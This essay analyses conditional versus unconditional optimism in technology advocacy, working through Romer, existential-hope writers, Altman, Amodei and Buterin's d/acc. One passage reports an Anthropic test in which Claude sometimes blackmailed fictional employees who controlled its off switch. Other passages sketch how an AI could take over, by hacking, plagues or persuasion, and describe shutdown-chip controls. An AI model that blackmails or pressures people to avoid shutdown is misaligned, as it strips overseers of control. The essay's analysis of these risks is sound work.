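# Conditional optimism and unconditional boosterism in technology advocacy

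## What separates conditional optimism from boosterism?

Conditional optimism is the view that people can get a good outcome if they do certain stated things first. In his 2016 blog post *Conditional Optimism*, the economist Paul Romer contrasted it with complacent optimism, which he compared to how a child feels when presents are on the way. A conditional optimist is more like a child who wants a treehouse and reckons that with some wood, some nails and a few friends talked into helping, the result could be "really cool". Pinker (2018) retold the contrast in *Enlightenment Now*.

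Boosterism means promoting a technology as good without stating what its benefits depend on. It differs from complacent optimism because a complacent optimist may not be promoting anything, and a booster may know the conditions but leave them out. Advocates of artificial intelligence (AI) make both conditional and unconditional promises, sometimes in the same essay.

Romer drew his contrast in an argument about growth and climate. At a conference that summer, Martin Stuermer presented a paper, written with Gregor Schwerhoff, showing that annual extraction of natural resources had risen a hundredfold or a thousandfold over two centuries, while prices had shown no long-run tendency to rise. Someone in the audience asked how to reconcile this optimistic result with climate change. Romer drew on endogenous growth theory, in which technological progress results from things people do. He argued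 that progress seems free only because it has cost so little compared with its benefits. Cheap innovation can go in a bad direction just as easily. Because nobody pays for emitting greenhouse gases, inventors keep finding better ways to dig up fossil fuel.

Romer wanted a tax on greenhouse gases that starts very low, with a firm commitment to keep raising it. Innovators would expect the increases and start work at once on ways to avoid paying. He wrote that if policy steers discovery like this, people can end extreme poverty, raise living standards everywhere and begin to undo the damage to nature. He made the same point about jobs in *Why Nobel Prize winner Paul Romer sees the economy*, a radio interview with Brancaccio and Mehta (2018). A century ago, people feared that machines would destroy work. Romer said things turned out well because a movement for universal high school education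 prepared people for the new jobs. This is a good illustration of a conditional claim but fairly thin evidence for it, because such a claim needs an estimate of how the century would have gone without the schools, and he gave none.

### The arithmetic of an "if"

"The future will be good if C happens" and "the future will be good" are different claims, and a basic rule of probability connects them:

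$$P(\text{good}) = P(\text{good}\mid C)\,P(C) + P(\text{good}\mid \text{not } C)\,P(\text{not } C)$$

Suppose a technology has a 0.9 chance of a good outcome if condition C holds and a 0.1 chance if it doesn't, and the chance that C holds is 0.4. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42. An advocate who says "if we do C, this will very probably go well" is telling the truth, but a listener who forgets the condition will believe the chance is 0.9, more than double the real figure. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann calls one version of this mistake "foreshortening the conditional", which means treating a merely possible "if" as settled once somebody has stated the "then".

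The condition also tells people where to work, as small changes to the example show.

| Change to the example | New total | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that C holds rises from 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Chance of a good outcome without C rises from 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Chance of a good outcome with C rises from 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.04 |

On these numbers, working on the condition is more valuable than improving the technology for the case where everything already goes right. Preparing for C to fail is a close second. The order could change with other numbers, or if the costs of each kind of work were very different. The 0.08 is also only right if C helps to cause the good outcome. If competent governments tend to produce both C and the good outcome, then pushing C through under an incompetent government will help less than the table implies.

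Separating the chance that a condition is met from what would follow if it were can also narrow a disagreement. In Quartz's *Why the newest Nobel laureate is optimistic about beating climate change*, the two economists who shared the 2018 prize both wanted a price on carbon, but Romer sounded hopeful and William Nordhaus was not optimistic. Nordhaus's work points to a global carbon tax as the most efficient remedy, and he doubted the prospects because governments are so reluctant to impose one. He was talking about the chance that governments would act, while Romer was talking mostly about what would follow if they did. Romer had granted in 2016 that getting the United States to take the lead would be difficult.

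The formula leaves out how good or bad the outcomes are, so a 10% chance of mild disappointment counts the same as a 10% chance of human extinction. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) instead uses expected value, the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. It defines an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of expected value, and an "existential eucatastrophe" as an event that greatly increases it. The origin of life may have been an existential eucatastrophe. Existential hope is the chance of such an event, and the term has since also become the name of a programme of describing very good futures.

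Their definitions fit the invented example closely. Count a good long-term future as 1 and a bad one as 0. Before anyone knows whether C will come about, the expected value is 0.42. It rises to 0.9 if C comes about and falls to 0.1 if C fails for good, a loss of about three-quarters. When the stakes are that large, meeting the condition is itself the eucatastrophe. Cotton-Barratt's *Increasing existential hope as an effective cause* described a similar practical approach, which is to find something that would greatly raise the expected value of the future, such as more long-term governance, and try to bring it about.

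Two other programmes take opposite views of C. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed d/acc, or speeding up defensive and decentralising technologies ahead of dangerous ones. He argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that the direction of progress matters as well as its size. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the view that technology, and AI above all, should advance as fast as possible. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, its pseudonymous co-founder Beff Jezos announced it on Twitter in May 2022. Two months later, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos asked readers to have "faith in the dynamical adaptation process" of markets and evolution and to distrust top-down control.

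Even so, e/acc does involve judgments about probability. According to *What is up with e/acc*, a post on the forum LessWrong, most adherents think AI is extremely unlikely to escape human control, or at least unlikely enough that the lives it saves would far outnumber the expected deaths. People who believe this put the chance of safety close to 1, and at exactly 1 their optimism would no longer depend on AI being safe. Jezos's notes also include the condition that regulators leave the process alone.

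### Works, safe, shared

Promises about technology tend to depend on three kinds of conditions: the technology has to work, it has to be safe, and its gains have to reach people other than its owners. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, addressed all three in a short June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*. He treated the first as mostly done, writing that "the least-likely part of the work is behind us". He suggested solving the alignment problem next, and then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country.

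Even the first condition is unclear, because people disagree about what would count as success. By one definition, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as good as a human at every intellectual task. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses the lower standard of "almost any" intellectual task, and *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the term as "overloaded". The condition in a promise that begins "once we have AGI" can therefore be met years earlier under one definition than under another.

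Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The glossary entry in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers intended behaviour, goals and values, and notes that current work focuses more on behaviour. Altman asked for a robust guarantee that AI systems act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term", which is a much stronger requirement. His example of misaligned AI was the social media feed, which keeps people scrolling against their own long-term preferences. But such a feed arguably does what its developers intend, so it can meet the first definition of alignment and still fail Altman's. The condition "if we solve alignment" is therefore much less likely to be met in Altman's sense.

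Meeting one condition may not be enough to secure the other two. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) disagreed with the many writers on AI risk who think development can safely go on once alignment is solved. One of his examples is the public comment system, or any office that takes applications and filings. Such systems have always relied on the time and money it takes to write hundreds of submissions. AI removes that barrier, and the office is overwhelmed even though no single submission broke a rule and no AI system disobeyed its user. He also cited an experiment by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow a written set of ethical principles. Organisations of several such models met business goals better than single models did, but scored worse on ethics.

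Großmann conceded that none of the group experiments he cited showed that the agents started out perfectly aligned. The experiments support the claim that today's alignment training does not carry over from one agent to a group, which is narrower than the claim in his title. The comment-system example does not have this weakness and is enough to show that safe AI and a good result for society are separate conditions.

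When a good outcome depends on several conditions, their probabilities multiply. Suppose the chance that a technology works is 0.8, the chance that it is safe if it works is 0.6, and the chance that its gains spread if it works and is safe is 0.5. The chance of all three is 0.24, even though none of the individual estimates seems pessimistic.

Großmann's advice belongs in the second row of the table. He doubts that anyone can guarantee alignment across open-ended use, and he warns that waiting for a solution that may never come could delay measures people already need. He would rather spend now on institutions that can absorb harm. That is a way to improve the outcome when C fails, but an advocate who talks only about meeting C will tend to overlook it.

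### Conditions and disclaimers

A conditional optimist states what must be done and who must do it, and changes their advice if nobody does. Romer meets this test because his condition is that governments, starting with the United States, adopt a rising tax, and he saw no basis for optimism without such policies. A disclaimer can also contain an "if", but it doesn't make its author a conditional optimist because it doesn't specify an action or who should take it.

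Jeff Bezos, then running Amazon, gave a borderline example in 2019 when the journalist Brad Stone asked him about climate change. He said that when ingenuity, determination and passion get involved, "you can invent your way out of any box", and that he was sure people would do it. His answer states conditions, but nobody could check whether they had been met except by waiting to see whether the problem was solved.

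A condition can also be too vague to be useful. Altman wrote that with abundant intelligence and energy "(and good governance)" people could in theory have anything else. If good governance just means whatever governance leads to good results, the sentence is true by definition and gives no guidance. Good governance would be a usable condition if he said which laws or institutions he meant and who should set them up.

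Altman's two-step path is harder to classify. He proposes to "solve the alignment problem" and "then" make superintelligence widely available, which seems to put safety first. Yet his essay opens by announcing that the takeoff has already started. Jackson, in *Sam Altman Reveals How Superintelligence Will Transform the 2030s*, found it unclear whether Altman thought the safety problems had to be dealt with before pushing on. The essay doesn't settle this, so his first step could be either a condition or a disclaimer.

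In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Altman for publishing the essay but criticised it as an attempt to convince people that everything will be fine, when Mowshowitz thinks that by default it will not be. *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* took the essay's central thesis to be that AI is "all upside". That summary is wrong, because Altman wrote that whole classes of jobs would go away and that some things would go really wrong. But the mistake is easy to make, because the two steps come near the end, after many sentences about what will happen.

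### Optimism as a stance

So far optimism has meant a forecast with a number attached, but it can also be closer to a policy. The philosopher John Danaher made this case in *Techno-Optimism*, the most systematic treatment of the subject. He defined techno-optimism as the stance that technology plays a key role in ensuring that good prevails over bad. By a stance he meant a collection of beliefs and attitudes that commits a person over time. In its strongest form, good is certain to prevail by a wide margin, and technology is both necessary and sufficient for this. In its weakest form, good may prevail by a small margin, and technology is important but not decisive.

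Danaher thought the strong form of techno-optimism indefensible. Nobody can predict technology far enough ahead, and technology alone can't ensure that the good prevails, because inventors can also produce nuclear bombs. Something has to select the good ideas, but markets select profitable ones and democracies select popular ones, and neither selects specifically for what makes the good prevail. He therefore found techno-optimism "most credible when it is conditional upon social institutions". This is close to Romer's position, though Danaher reached it by a different argument.

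Survey evidence suggests that many people have something like a stance on technology before they consider any particular promise about it. *Conditional Values* (2026), a study of attitudes to AI across countries, found that a general belief in the benefits of science and technology was the strongest predictor of favourable views of AI, although the strength of the link varied by setting. Someone with that belief may agree with a hopeful essay about AI without weighing the conditions it sets.

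The version Danaher defended has four parts. First, it is rational to believe that technology could help the good prevail. Second, whether it does depends partly on what people do together. Third, believing that they can succeed makes success more likely, because it makes them more likely to act. Fourth, people should therefore cultivate that belief and act on it. The third part separates this optimism from forecasting. A forecaster takes the chance of success as given, but on Danaher's account optimism affects that chance, as when a child's confidence persuades the neighbours to bring their hammers and help.

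Danaher's evidence for that third part comes from studies of individuals. In them, people with HIV or breast cancer who believed they could affect the outcome tended to do better, perhaps because they felt less stress and took better care of themselves. Most people who read a hopeful essay about AI can't align a model or pass a law, so their confidence can help only through voting, funding, campaigning or a choice of career. Danaher saw that his theory had to apply to groups as well as individuals, but the studies he cited don't test whether it can.

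## What do existential-hope writers say a good future depends on?

Danaher treated optimism as an attitude that people can cultivate. For Cotton-Barratt and Ord, existential hope is the probability of a eucatastrophe, a word J. R. R. Tolkien used for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. Even a gloomy person can therefore believe there is plenty of existential hope. Cotton-Barratt and Ord wanted a counterpart to existential risk, which people can also raise or lower. In the comments under Cotton-Barratt's forum post on the paper, one of the two considered "existential dream" but thought it fit less well, because a dream doesn't sound like something you can increase or decrease. Earlier drafts had used only "existential eucatastrophe", but most people would see "catastrophe" in it and assume it meant something bad.

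Cotton-Barratt and Ord illustrated the idea with a totalitarian regime that takes over the earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escape. If that chance is 5%, and a free future is worth 100 and permanent dictatorship 0, the expected value of the future under the regime is 5. Closing off the escape route would reduce that value to 0, a second existential catastrophe after the takeover, whereas an escape would raise it to 100, a eucatastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord meant objective probabilities, so how people under the regime feel about their prospects doesn't affect these values.

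The analysis in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, has an odd implication for confident people. In the earlier example, the chance of a good future is 0.9 if condition C holds and 0.1 if it fails. Raising the chance of C from 0.4 to 0.95 brings the expected value to 0.86. If C then holds, the expected value rises by less than 5%, whereas it more than doubled when the chance of C was 0.4. If C fails, it falls by 88%. People who are nearly sure that AI will be safe therefore have almost nothing left to hope for in this technical sense, though they could still lose nearly everything.

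When the chance of C is intermediate, raising it both lowers existential risk and increases existential hope. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested dividing the work between people who avert specific threats and people who make the world "robustly well-prepared" for whatever comes. Greaves found this distinction obscure, because if what comes is more danger, preparing for it is also a way of reducing risk. Space settlement is one exception to the overlap between risk and hope. It could be a eucatastrophe, but its absence would not be a catastrophe, because never settling another planet is not an event. For AI, though, the two jobs mostly coincide, since getting a powerful system to behave as intended both averts a disaster and makes the good future more likely.

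Cotton-Barratt and Ord set almost no conditions because they were writing about definitions. They didn't say which eucatastrophe to aim for next, who should bring it about or how likely it was. Greaves listed some candidates from other writers, including space settlement, human enhancement and "friendly" advanced AI, and left open whether anyone can do much to bring them about.

### Hopes and risks at the Foresight Institute

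The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, turned existential hope into a programme. Its founders set out in 1986 to secure the benefits of powerful new technologies and develop strategies for avoiding accidents and misuse. Allison Duettmann, now the institute's president, founded the website ExistentialHope.com. She wanted people to replace fatalism with "intelligent optimism", the belief that sublime futures are within reach "if we reach for them" (quoted in Moore 2018). She also wanted tools that would prompt people to act, and the site suggested things to do as well as things to read.

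The meaning of "existential hope" has shifted since 2015. *What if the future could actually be good?*, the introduction to the programme's newsletter, defines it as "the belief that we can build a future" in which humanity flourishes. This is closer to Danaher's stance than to the 2015 definition, which referred to the chance of a good future rather than a belief about that chance.

The programme's staff paired hopes with risks most explicitly after a one-day workshop in San Francisco. Duettmann and Erkers (2023), in *Existential Hope Day 2023*, called for a balanced approach to the future "that recognizes both risks and opportunities". The participants wrote six short scenarios, and these differ a lot in how much of the balance they keep:

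- "Epistemic Revolution" is a future in which AI lets people learn far faster. Its authors named two obstacles, which were protecting privacy and keeping control of AI's abundance out of the hands of a few.
- "Flying Cows" has unlimited clean energy and flying e-bikes. Climate change and corporate control of AI were "massive challenges" on the way, but the authors didn't explain how anyone overcame them.
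- In "AI-Enabled Personal Flourishing", AI helps people make choices that fit their deeper values, and society has to make sure that AI shares those values.
- In "Good Singularity", technology advances at an "optimum rate" and always in line with human values.
- "Multigenerational Habitat in Space" and "Human-AI Partnership/Paretotopia" describe abundance and cooperation without any obstacle.

"Good Singularity" assumes that AI is aligned without explaining how that would happen. The signs of progress offered for the first ten years, such as fewer wars and higher approval ratings for Congress, might indicate that society was getting healthier, but they wouldn't help anyone align an AI system. None of the six scenarios comes with a probability, and responsibility for meeting the conditions usually falls to an unspecified "we" or "society".

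The programme's later statements are shorter and vaguer. According to the newsletter's introduction, great outcomes "aren't guaranteed, but they're possible if we act intentionally and ambitiously". The hosts of *The Existential Hope Podcast* explore how the future could be much better "if we steer it wisely". These conditions have the same weakness as Altman's "good governance", because people could call almost any action wise once it had turned out well. The programme's own page, *Existential Hope*, states no condition. It says only that much of today's attention goes to threats and that the programme aims to coordinate people "towards flourishing futures".

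### Benefits first

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described in much more detail what the world might look like 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives. He used the term for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies.

Amodei's boldest predictions were about health. He argued that a few major discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. The gene-editing method CRISPR is an example. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes in general. Amodei concluded that talent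 is the main bottleneck, and that powerful AI could speed up such discoveries at least tenfold and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. He was very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because experiments take time however clever the experimenter is.

He guessed that the results would include treatments for nearly all natural infectious disease, a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, cures for most mental illness and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He discussed at length how these depend on the speed of experiments, the quality of data, the complexity of living things and the rules for clinical trials. Of the three kinds of conditions, these concern whether the technology would work. He left whether its gains would be shared for a later section, and neither of the two sections on health includes a condition about safety.

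Amodei set out the safety conditions earlier in the essay. In the opening paragraphs he called the risks the only thing standing between humanity and a fundamentally positive future, and he offered the essay as a picture of the world "if everything goes right". After that he mentioned alignment just once, a couple of thousand words before the passage on the 150-year lifespan, in an aside on why AI would respect laws and avoid harming people. He wrote that an aligned AI would want to do so, and that "if we have an unaligned AI, we're back to talking about risks".

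Amodei started repeating his conditions when he turned to poverty. He was less confident about it because economies depend on human institutions, many of them weak or corrupt. He assigned the work to AI companies and to policymakers in rich countries, and asked readers to remember throughout that success "is not guaranteed and depends on our collective efforts". He thought perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, given a huge effort in global health, philanthropy and political advocacy. His target for economic growth in the developing world was 20% a year, which he called "a dream scenario, not what happens by default". He said this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years. Ignoring population growth, an income of $2,000 per person would grow to about $5,000 after five years at that rate and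 about $12,400 after ten, so his growth rate fits only the later date.

His conditions were strictest for peace and governance. He saw no strong reason to think AI would favour democracy, since it can help censors and propagandists as well as dissidents. He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the AI supply chain, build quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries, then offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. This would take close cooperation between democratic governments and private companies. He wrote that the triumph of liberal democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely".

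That remark is the closest Amodei came to estimating whether one of his main conditions would hold. A world with cured diseases, less poverty and thriving democracies can't be more probable than thriving democracies alone. So by his own account the complete vision was perhaps not likely, though this is hard to tell from the health sections. He gave figures for lifespans, cancer rates and economic growth, but none for how likely the conditions were to hold.

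In the last part of the essay, Amodei repeated "if everything goes right" and wrote that the good world would take a huge amount of effort and struggle. But a few paragraphs later he argued that simple intuitions about fairness and cooperation lead, step by step, to democracy and the rule of law. He thought that, at least as a statistical tendency, "this is where humanity was already headed", and that AI could get people there sooner. This argument is hard to reconcile with "perhaps not even likely", and someone who remembered only the ending could take Amodei for a complacent optimist.

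### Risks second

In January 2026, Amodei turned to the dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He described the earlier essay as the dream of a civilisation "where the risks had been addressed", a more exact condition than "if everything goes right". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the new essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. In the remedies, Amodei also spelled out his conditions and who should meet them.

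| Risk | What has to happen | Who has to do it | Amodei on the chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems turn against people | Reliable training, tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, monitoring, public disclosure, transparency laws | AI companies and legislators | Optimistic overall, but worried about the laws and the least responsible companies |
| Someone uses AI to kill on a large scale | Filters on models, screening of gene-synthesis orders, targeted laws, better defences against disease | AI companies and governments | "a serious risk of a major attack" |
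| A government or company uses AI to seize power | No chip sales to China's government, AI for democracies within limits, an international taboo on the worst uses | Mainly democratic governments | No estimate |
| Mass job losses and concentrated wealth | Better data, help for displaced staff, philanthropy, progressive taxes | Companies, rich people and governments | The measures only buy time |
| Side effects of very fast progress | Trustworthy AI that helps people foresee and prevent problems | "We" | Not guaranteed |

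In 2026, Amodei restored most of what he had set aside in 2024. He expanded a single aside on alignment into a long section with evidence from Anthropic's own tests, including one in which its model Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled its off switch. In 2024 he had predicted treatments for nearly all "natural" infectious disease, which left out engineered diseases. Now he worried that AI could talk an average person through making and releasing a biological weapon. Checks outside AI were weak too. In an MIT study he cited, 36 of 38 gene-synthesis companies filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu.

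He even added a safety condition to the promises about health. He wrote that much longer lives and greater intelligence could be good "if responsibly done", but that efforts to make people smarter might also make them more unstable or hungrier for power. He also changed his forecast about jobs. In 2024 he expected human workers to stay relevant in the short term because of comparative advantage, the principle that people can gain from trade even with someone who is better at everything. In 2025 he predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He defended that prediction in the 2026 essay and argued that comparative advantage would start to break down if AI became thousands of times more productive than people.

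The second essay still doesn't estimate how likely people are to meet the conditions. Amodei wrote that if people act decisively and carefully, "our odds are good". Those are the odds of a good outcome if the conditions are met, and his evidence on whether they will be met was mixed. California and New York had passed transparency laws that Anthropic supported. But American policymakers had largely rejected the chip export controls and modest AI regulation that he considered basic, and he feared that with trillions of dollars a year at stake, it would be very hard to impose any restraint.

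Some of Amodei's conditions also work against each other. Building AI carefully takes time, but he thought democracies also had to stay ahead of autocracies. To do that they need powerful AI, which their own governments could turn against their citizens. An overreaction to bioterrorism could lead to a surveillance state. Because meeting one condition can make another harder to meet, the chance of meeting them all is lower than multiplying their separate chances would suggest. Amodei's solution was to deny chips to autocracies, which would give democracies a few years' lead that they could use to build AI more carefully. The plan depends heavily on export controls, one of the measures he said policymakers had mostly rejected.

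In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged Amodei's essay "entirely consistent" with his previous statements and work. That seems right about the risks, since Amodei had said in 2024 that he thinks and talks about them a lot. But this consistency doesn't help people who read only one of the essays, which were published more than a year apart.

### The case for writing about benefits separately

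Amodei wrote a separate essay on benefits mainly to motivate people. He thought people need something to fight for, and that fear "is one kind of motivator, but it's not enough". He also chose detail over hedging because he believed a concrete vision does more for discussion than a heavily qualified one.

Rudolf and Florence also observed, in *Positive visions for AI*, that visions of AI's upside have shrunk as the technology has come closer, partly because safety researchers who expect a catastrophe concentrate on preventing it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, makes a similar case in *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology*, which calls positive visions a "compass and catalyst" for progress. The projects it lists include AI Pathways, a pair of Foresight scenarios built around controllable AI tools and d/acc. In July 2026, the Future of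 Life Institute announced a recommended grant of $485,000 to expand the Existential Hope programme and create "compelling, actionable visions" (*Foresight Institute*, 2026).

This is a reasonable argument for describing benefits, but a weaker one for describing them apart from their conditions, because people who know what they are fighting for also need to know what achieving it requires. Amodei himself gave a good reason for talking mostly about risks. He thought market forces would deliver many of AI's benefits anyway, while people's actions could greatly change how likely the risks are. He also worried that praise for AI from an AI company would look like propaganda meant to distract from the downsides.

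The main objection is that a picture of benefits is easy to detach from its conditions. The six Foresight scenarios first appeared in a report whose introduction and conclusion both recommended balance. Each also has its own page on the programme's website, and Beatrice Erkers read all six aloud in a podcast episode, *Existential Hope Special* (2023). Listeners to "Flying Cows" still hear about climate change and corporate control of AI because the scenario itself mentions them, but "Paretotopia" has no such lines. An admiring review of Amodei's essay, Losey's *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'*, similarly separated benefits from conditions. It opened with a century of medical progress in a decade, cures for mental illness and relief from poverty, keeping the word "might" but giving no condition there.

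In a different debate, Greaves rejected a definition of humanity's potential as the value the future would have if people followed the best possible course of action. Many of the catastrophes that worry people, such as a permanent dictatorship, involve people failing to act well, so the definition's assumption rules out the cases that matter. Readers make the same mistake when they take "if everything goes right" as a forecast.

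A condition can be stated briefly. Amodei's warning that 20% growth won't happen by default takes one sentence, in the same bullet point as the figure, and he could have put a similar sentence next to the 150-year lifespan. Repeating every condition beside every benefit would be tiring to read, though, and he was right that vagueness has drawbacks.

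## What does defensive acceleration want in place first?

In November 2023, Vitalik Buterin described AI's benefits and dangers in a single essay, whereas Amodei later covered them in separate ones. Under Buterin's programme, d/acc, a good future depends on people building defences before dangerous technologies. He wrote that the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential.

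### Mountains and steppes

Buterin started with the benefits of technology. His chart of life expectancy over the past century shows the two world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward as dips that are small compared with the long rise. He concluded that delaying technology by even a decade would do great harm.

He didn't think these gains were automatic. New technology often repairs the damage older technology did, but only when people set out to make that happen. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels improved because decades of worry about the climate pushed engineers, companies and governments to work on them. Romer had said much the same about innovation and carbon taxes.

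AI might break the pattern. Buterin compared its arrival to humans overtaking monkeys rather than to the printing press. A superintelligent AI with almost any goal would seek resources and its own safety, and people could get in the way of both. AI could also make a dictatorship permanent, because automated surveillance would let a ruler watch everyone and robot armies would replace soldiers who might refuse an order. Even a friendly superintelligence might keep people as pets, with nothing important left to decide. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome such as extinction at 8% or 9%, slightly below his estimate from the year before.

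Because he feared dictators as well as machines, he disliked plans that give a small group extreme power and hope it behaves. He wanted to shift the balance between attack and defence in favour of defence. The Swiss can leave most power to their cantons and settle major questions by referendum partly because mountains make their country hard to invade, whereas people on the open steppes of Eurasia had to conquer or be conquered. Technology could also provide this kind of protection. For example, if scientists can make vaccines quickly, governments have less reason to police the people who spread a disease.

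The historical evidence that easy defence favours free government is thin. Buterin credited Switzerland's political skill as well as its mountains, and Afghanistan is also mountainous but doesn't have a free government. Easy defence may help free government survive, but it doesn't create it.

He sorted defence into four kinds, and gave many examples of each.

| Kind | What it protects against | One technology | How it helps |
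|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | War and broken supply chains | Starlink satellite internet | Kept Ukraine online during the invasion |
| Biological | Natural and engineered pandemics | Air filters in buildings | Remove viruses before people breathe them in |
| Cyber | Hacking and loss of privacy | Zero-knowledge proofs | Let people prove they are citizens of a country without revealing which citizens they are |
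| Informational | Scams and falsehoods, where people disagree about who the attacker is | Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter | Adds corrections that people across the political spectrum find helpful |

Community Notes shows what he means by defence without a central authority. Users vote on notes that other users attach to posts, and an algorithm looks for the numbers that best explain all the votes. Roughly, it assumes that

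$$\text{vote} = \text{user's friendliness} + \text{note's helpfulness} + (\text{user's polarity}\times\text{note's polarity})$$

Suppose a note has a polarity of 1. For partisan reasons, users with a polarity of 1 will rate it one point higher and users with a polarity of −1 one point lower. The algorithm attributes these differences to polarity and favours notes that still score high on helpfulness after it adjusts for them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin recalled a successful note correcting the novelist Stephen King, who had given a monthly figure for Covid deaths as a daily one. The correction suited one political side, but people on both sides could accept it.

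Buterin admitted that none of this dealt with superintelligence. One common proposal was a single international AI project. He ran nine small online polls that asked whether people would rather let one group have advanced AI ten years early or delay it ten years for everyone. Delay won all nine, seven of them by at least two to one. The researcher Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, pointed out that people who follow the co-founder of a decentralised currency are likely to oppose central control anyway.

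Another proposal was to have many competing AIs keep each other in check. Buterin doubted that this would last, because an AI that improves itself could pull far ahead of the rest. He had also learned from Ethereum that keeping a balance takes deliberate effort, which was needed to cut one program's share of the network from more than 70% to below 45%. He preferred to bring people and AI together, first through better tools, then through brain-computer interfaces and perhaps eventually by uploading minds. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, compared this to building an aeroplane around a bird and said competition would soon favour leaving the bird out. Buterin replied that intelligence is harder to separate from people than flight is from birds, since developers train AI on what people have written and filmed, but he granted that competition might eventually leave people out.

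### Adding a brake

The criticism that Buterin found most compelling came from some people in AI safety who expected AGI in three years and superintelligence three years after that. They thought air filters and secure computers would be fine if strong AI were 50 years away, but that on their timeline the world would also have to slow down the dangerous work. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) conceded that his first essay had offered little on this beyond vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence, and he proposed two measures.

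He was wary of ordinary regulation because it tends to fit the technology of the day. A proposed California law, SB 1047, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. Governments would also exempt their armed forces, which he considered the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

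His first choice was therefore liability, which lets people sue whoever caused the damage and doesn't require lawmakers to guess what the next model will look like. He wanted to start with users, because they decide what an AI does. Users who might have to pay for harm would demand tools that follow instructions, which he called "mecha suits for the human mind", rather than systems that act on their own. Many users could never pay for a catastrophe, so he thought it reasonable to hold deployers (companies that offer AI as a service) and developers liable too. He also suggested liability for owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe, which would give hospitals, laboratories and data centres a reason to buy the defences he wanted people to build.

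Legally actionable damage triggers liability. The prospect of a lawsuit can make companies careful, but nobody can sue after human extinction, and a company can't pay out more than it owns. Liability is therefore weakest against the disasters that worried Vitalik Buterin most.

The second measure was a "soft pause", which he would support only if he became convinced that liability was not enough. It would cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years if there were warning signs that nearly superintelligent AI was starting to do things that risked catastrophic damage. In one version, every new industrial AI machine would contain a secure chip that shuts it down unless it receives weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so nobody could keep one running without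 keeping them all running. Consumer devices would be exempt.

He ranked the pause second to liability because it is much more forceful, although he thought that merely having the option would do developers little harm. Liability applies all the time and encourages people to adopt defences. He called both "temporary stopgaps", reasoning that a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. The extra time is for building defences. An AI trying to take over might hack computers, release a plague or persuade people to trust it, and his cyber, biological and informational defences would each block one of those routes.

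For the pause to work, the chips must be in place before the warning signs appear. If the world's AI computing power doubles every year and every new machine has the chip from today, machines without it will still make up more than a tenth of the total for over three years, unless owners retire them early. A 90% cut will be impossible during that period, which on his critics' timetable is more than half the time left before superintelligence.

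### Can people tell defence from offence?

Buterin expected some technologies to be hard to classify, but he thought the distinction was still useful, just as the idea of freedom is useful even though people argue about whether taxes reduce or increase it. Nielsen thought the problem was more fundamental, because most technologies have more than one use. Many countries with nuclear weapons have described them as defensive. A vaccine saves lives, but a government can kill people by withholding it. Nielsen found it clearer to ask whose interests a technology serves, though even that is tricky, since people who spread conspiracy theories often believe they are helping.

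In 2025 Buterin proposed to build tools that are "naturally more effective" at building and protecting than at destroying. Air filters clearly meet this standard. Starlink is more doubtful, because an army can use it to coordinate an attack. It is also a poor example of decentralisation, since one company runs it. Solar panels let a household produce its own power, but it still depends on others to manufacture the panels.

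AI that finds software bugs is a harder case, since attackers and defenders can use the same program. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin argued that defenders would eventually win because developers could run it on their code before anyone else saw the code. Wiblin doubted that this would carry over to biology, because nobody can patch the human body the way programmers can quickly patch a computer.

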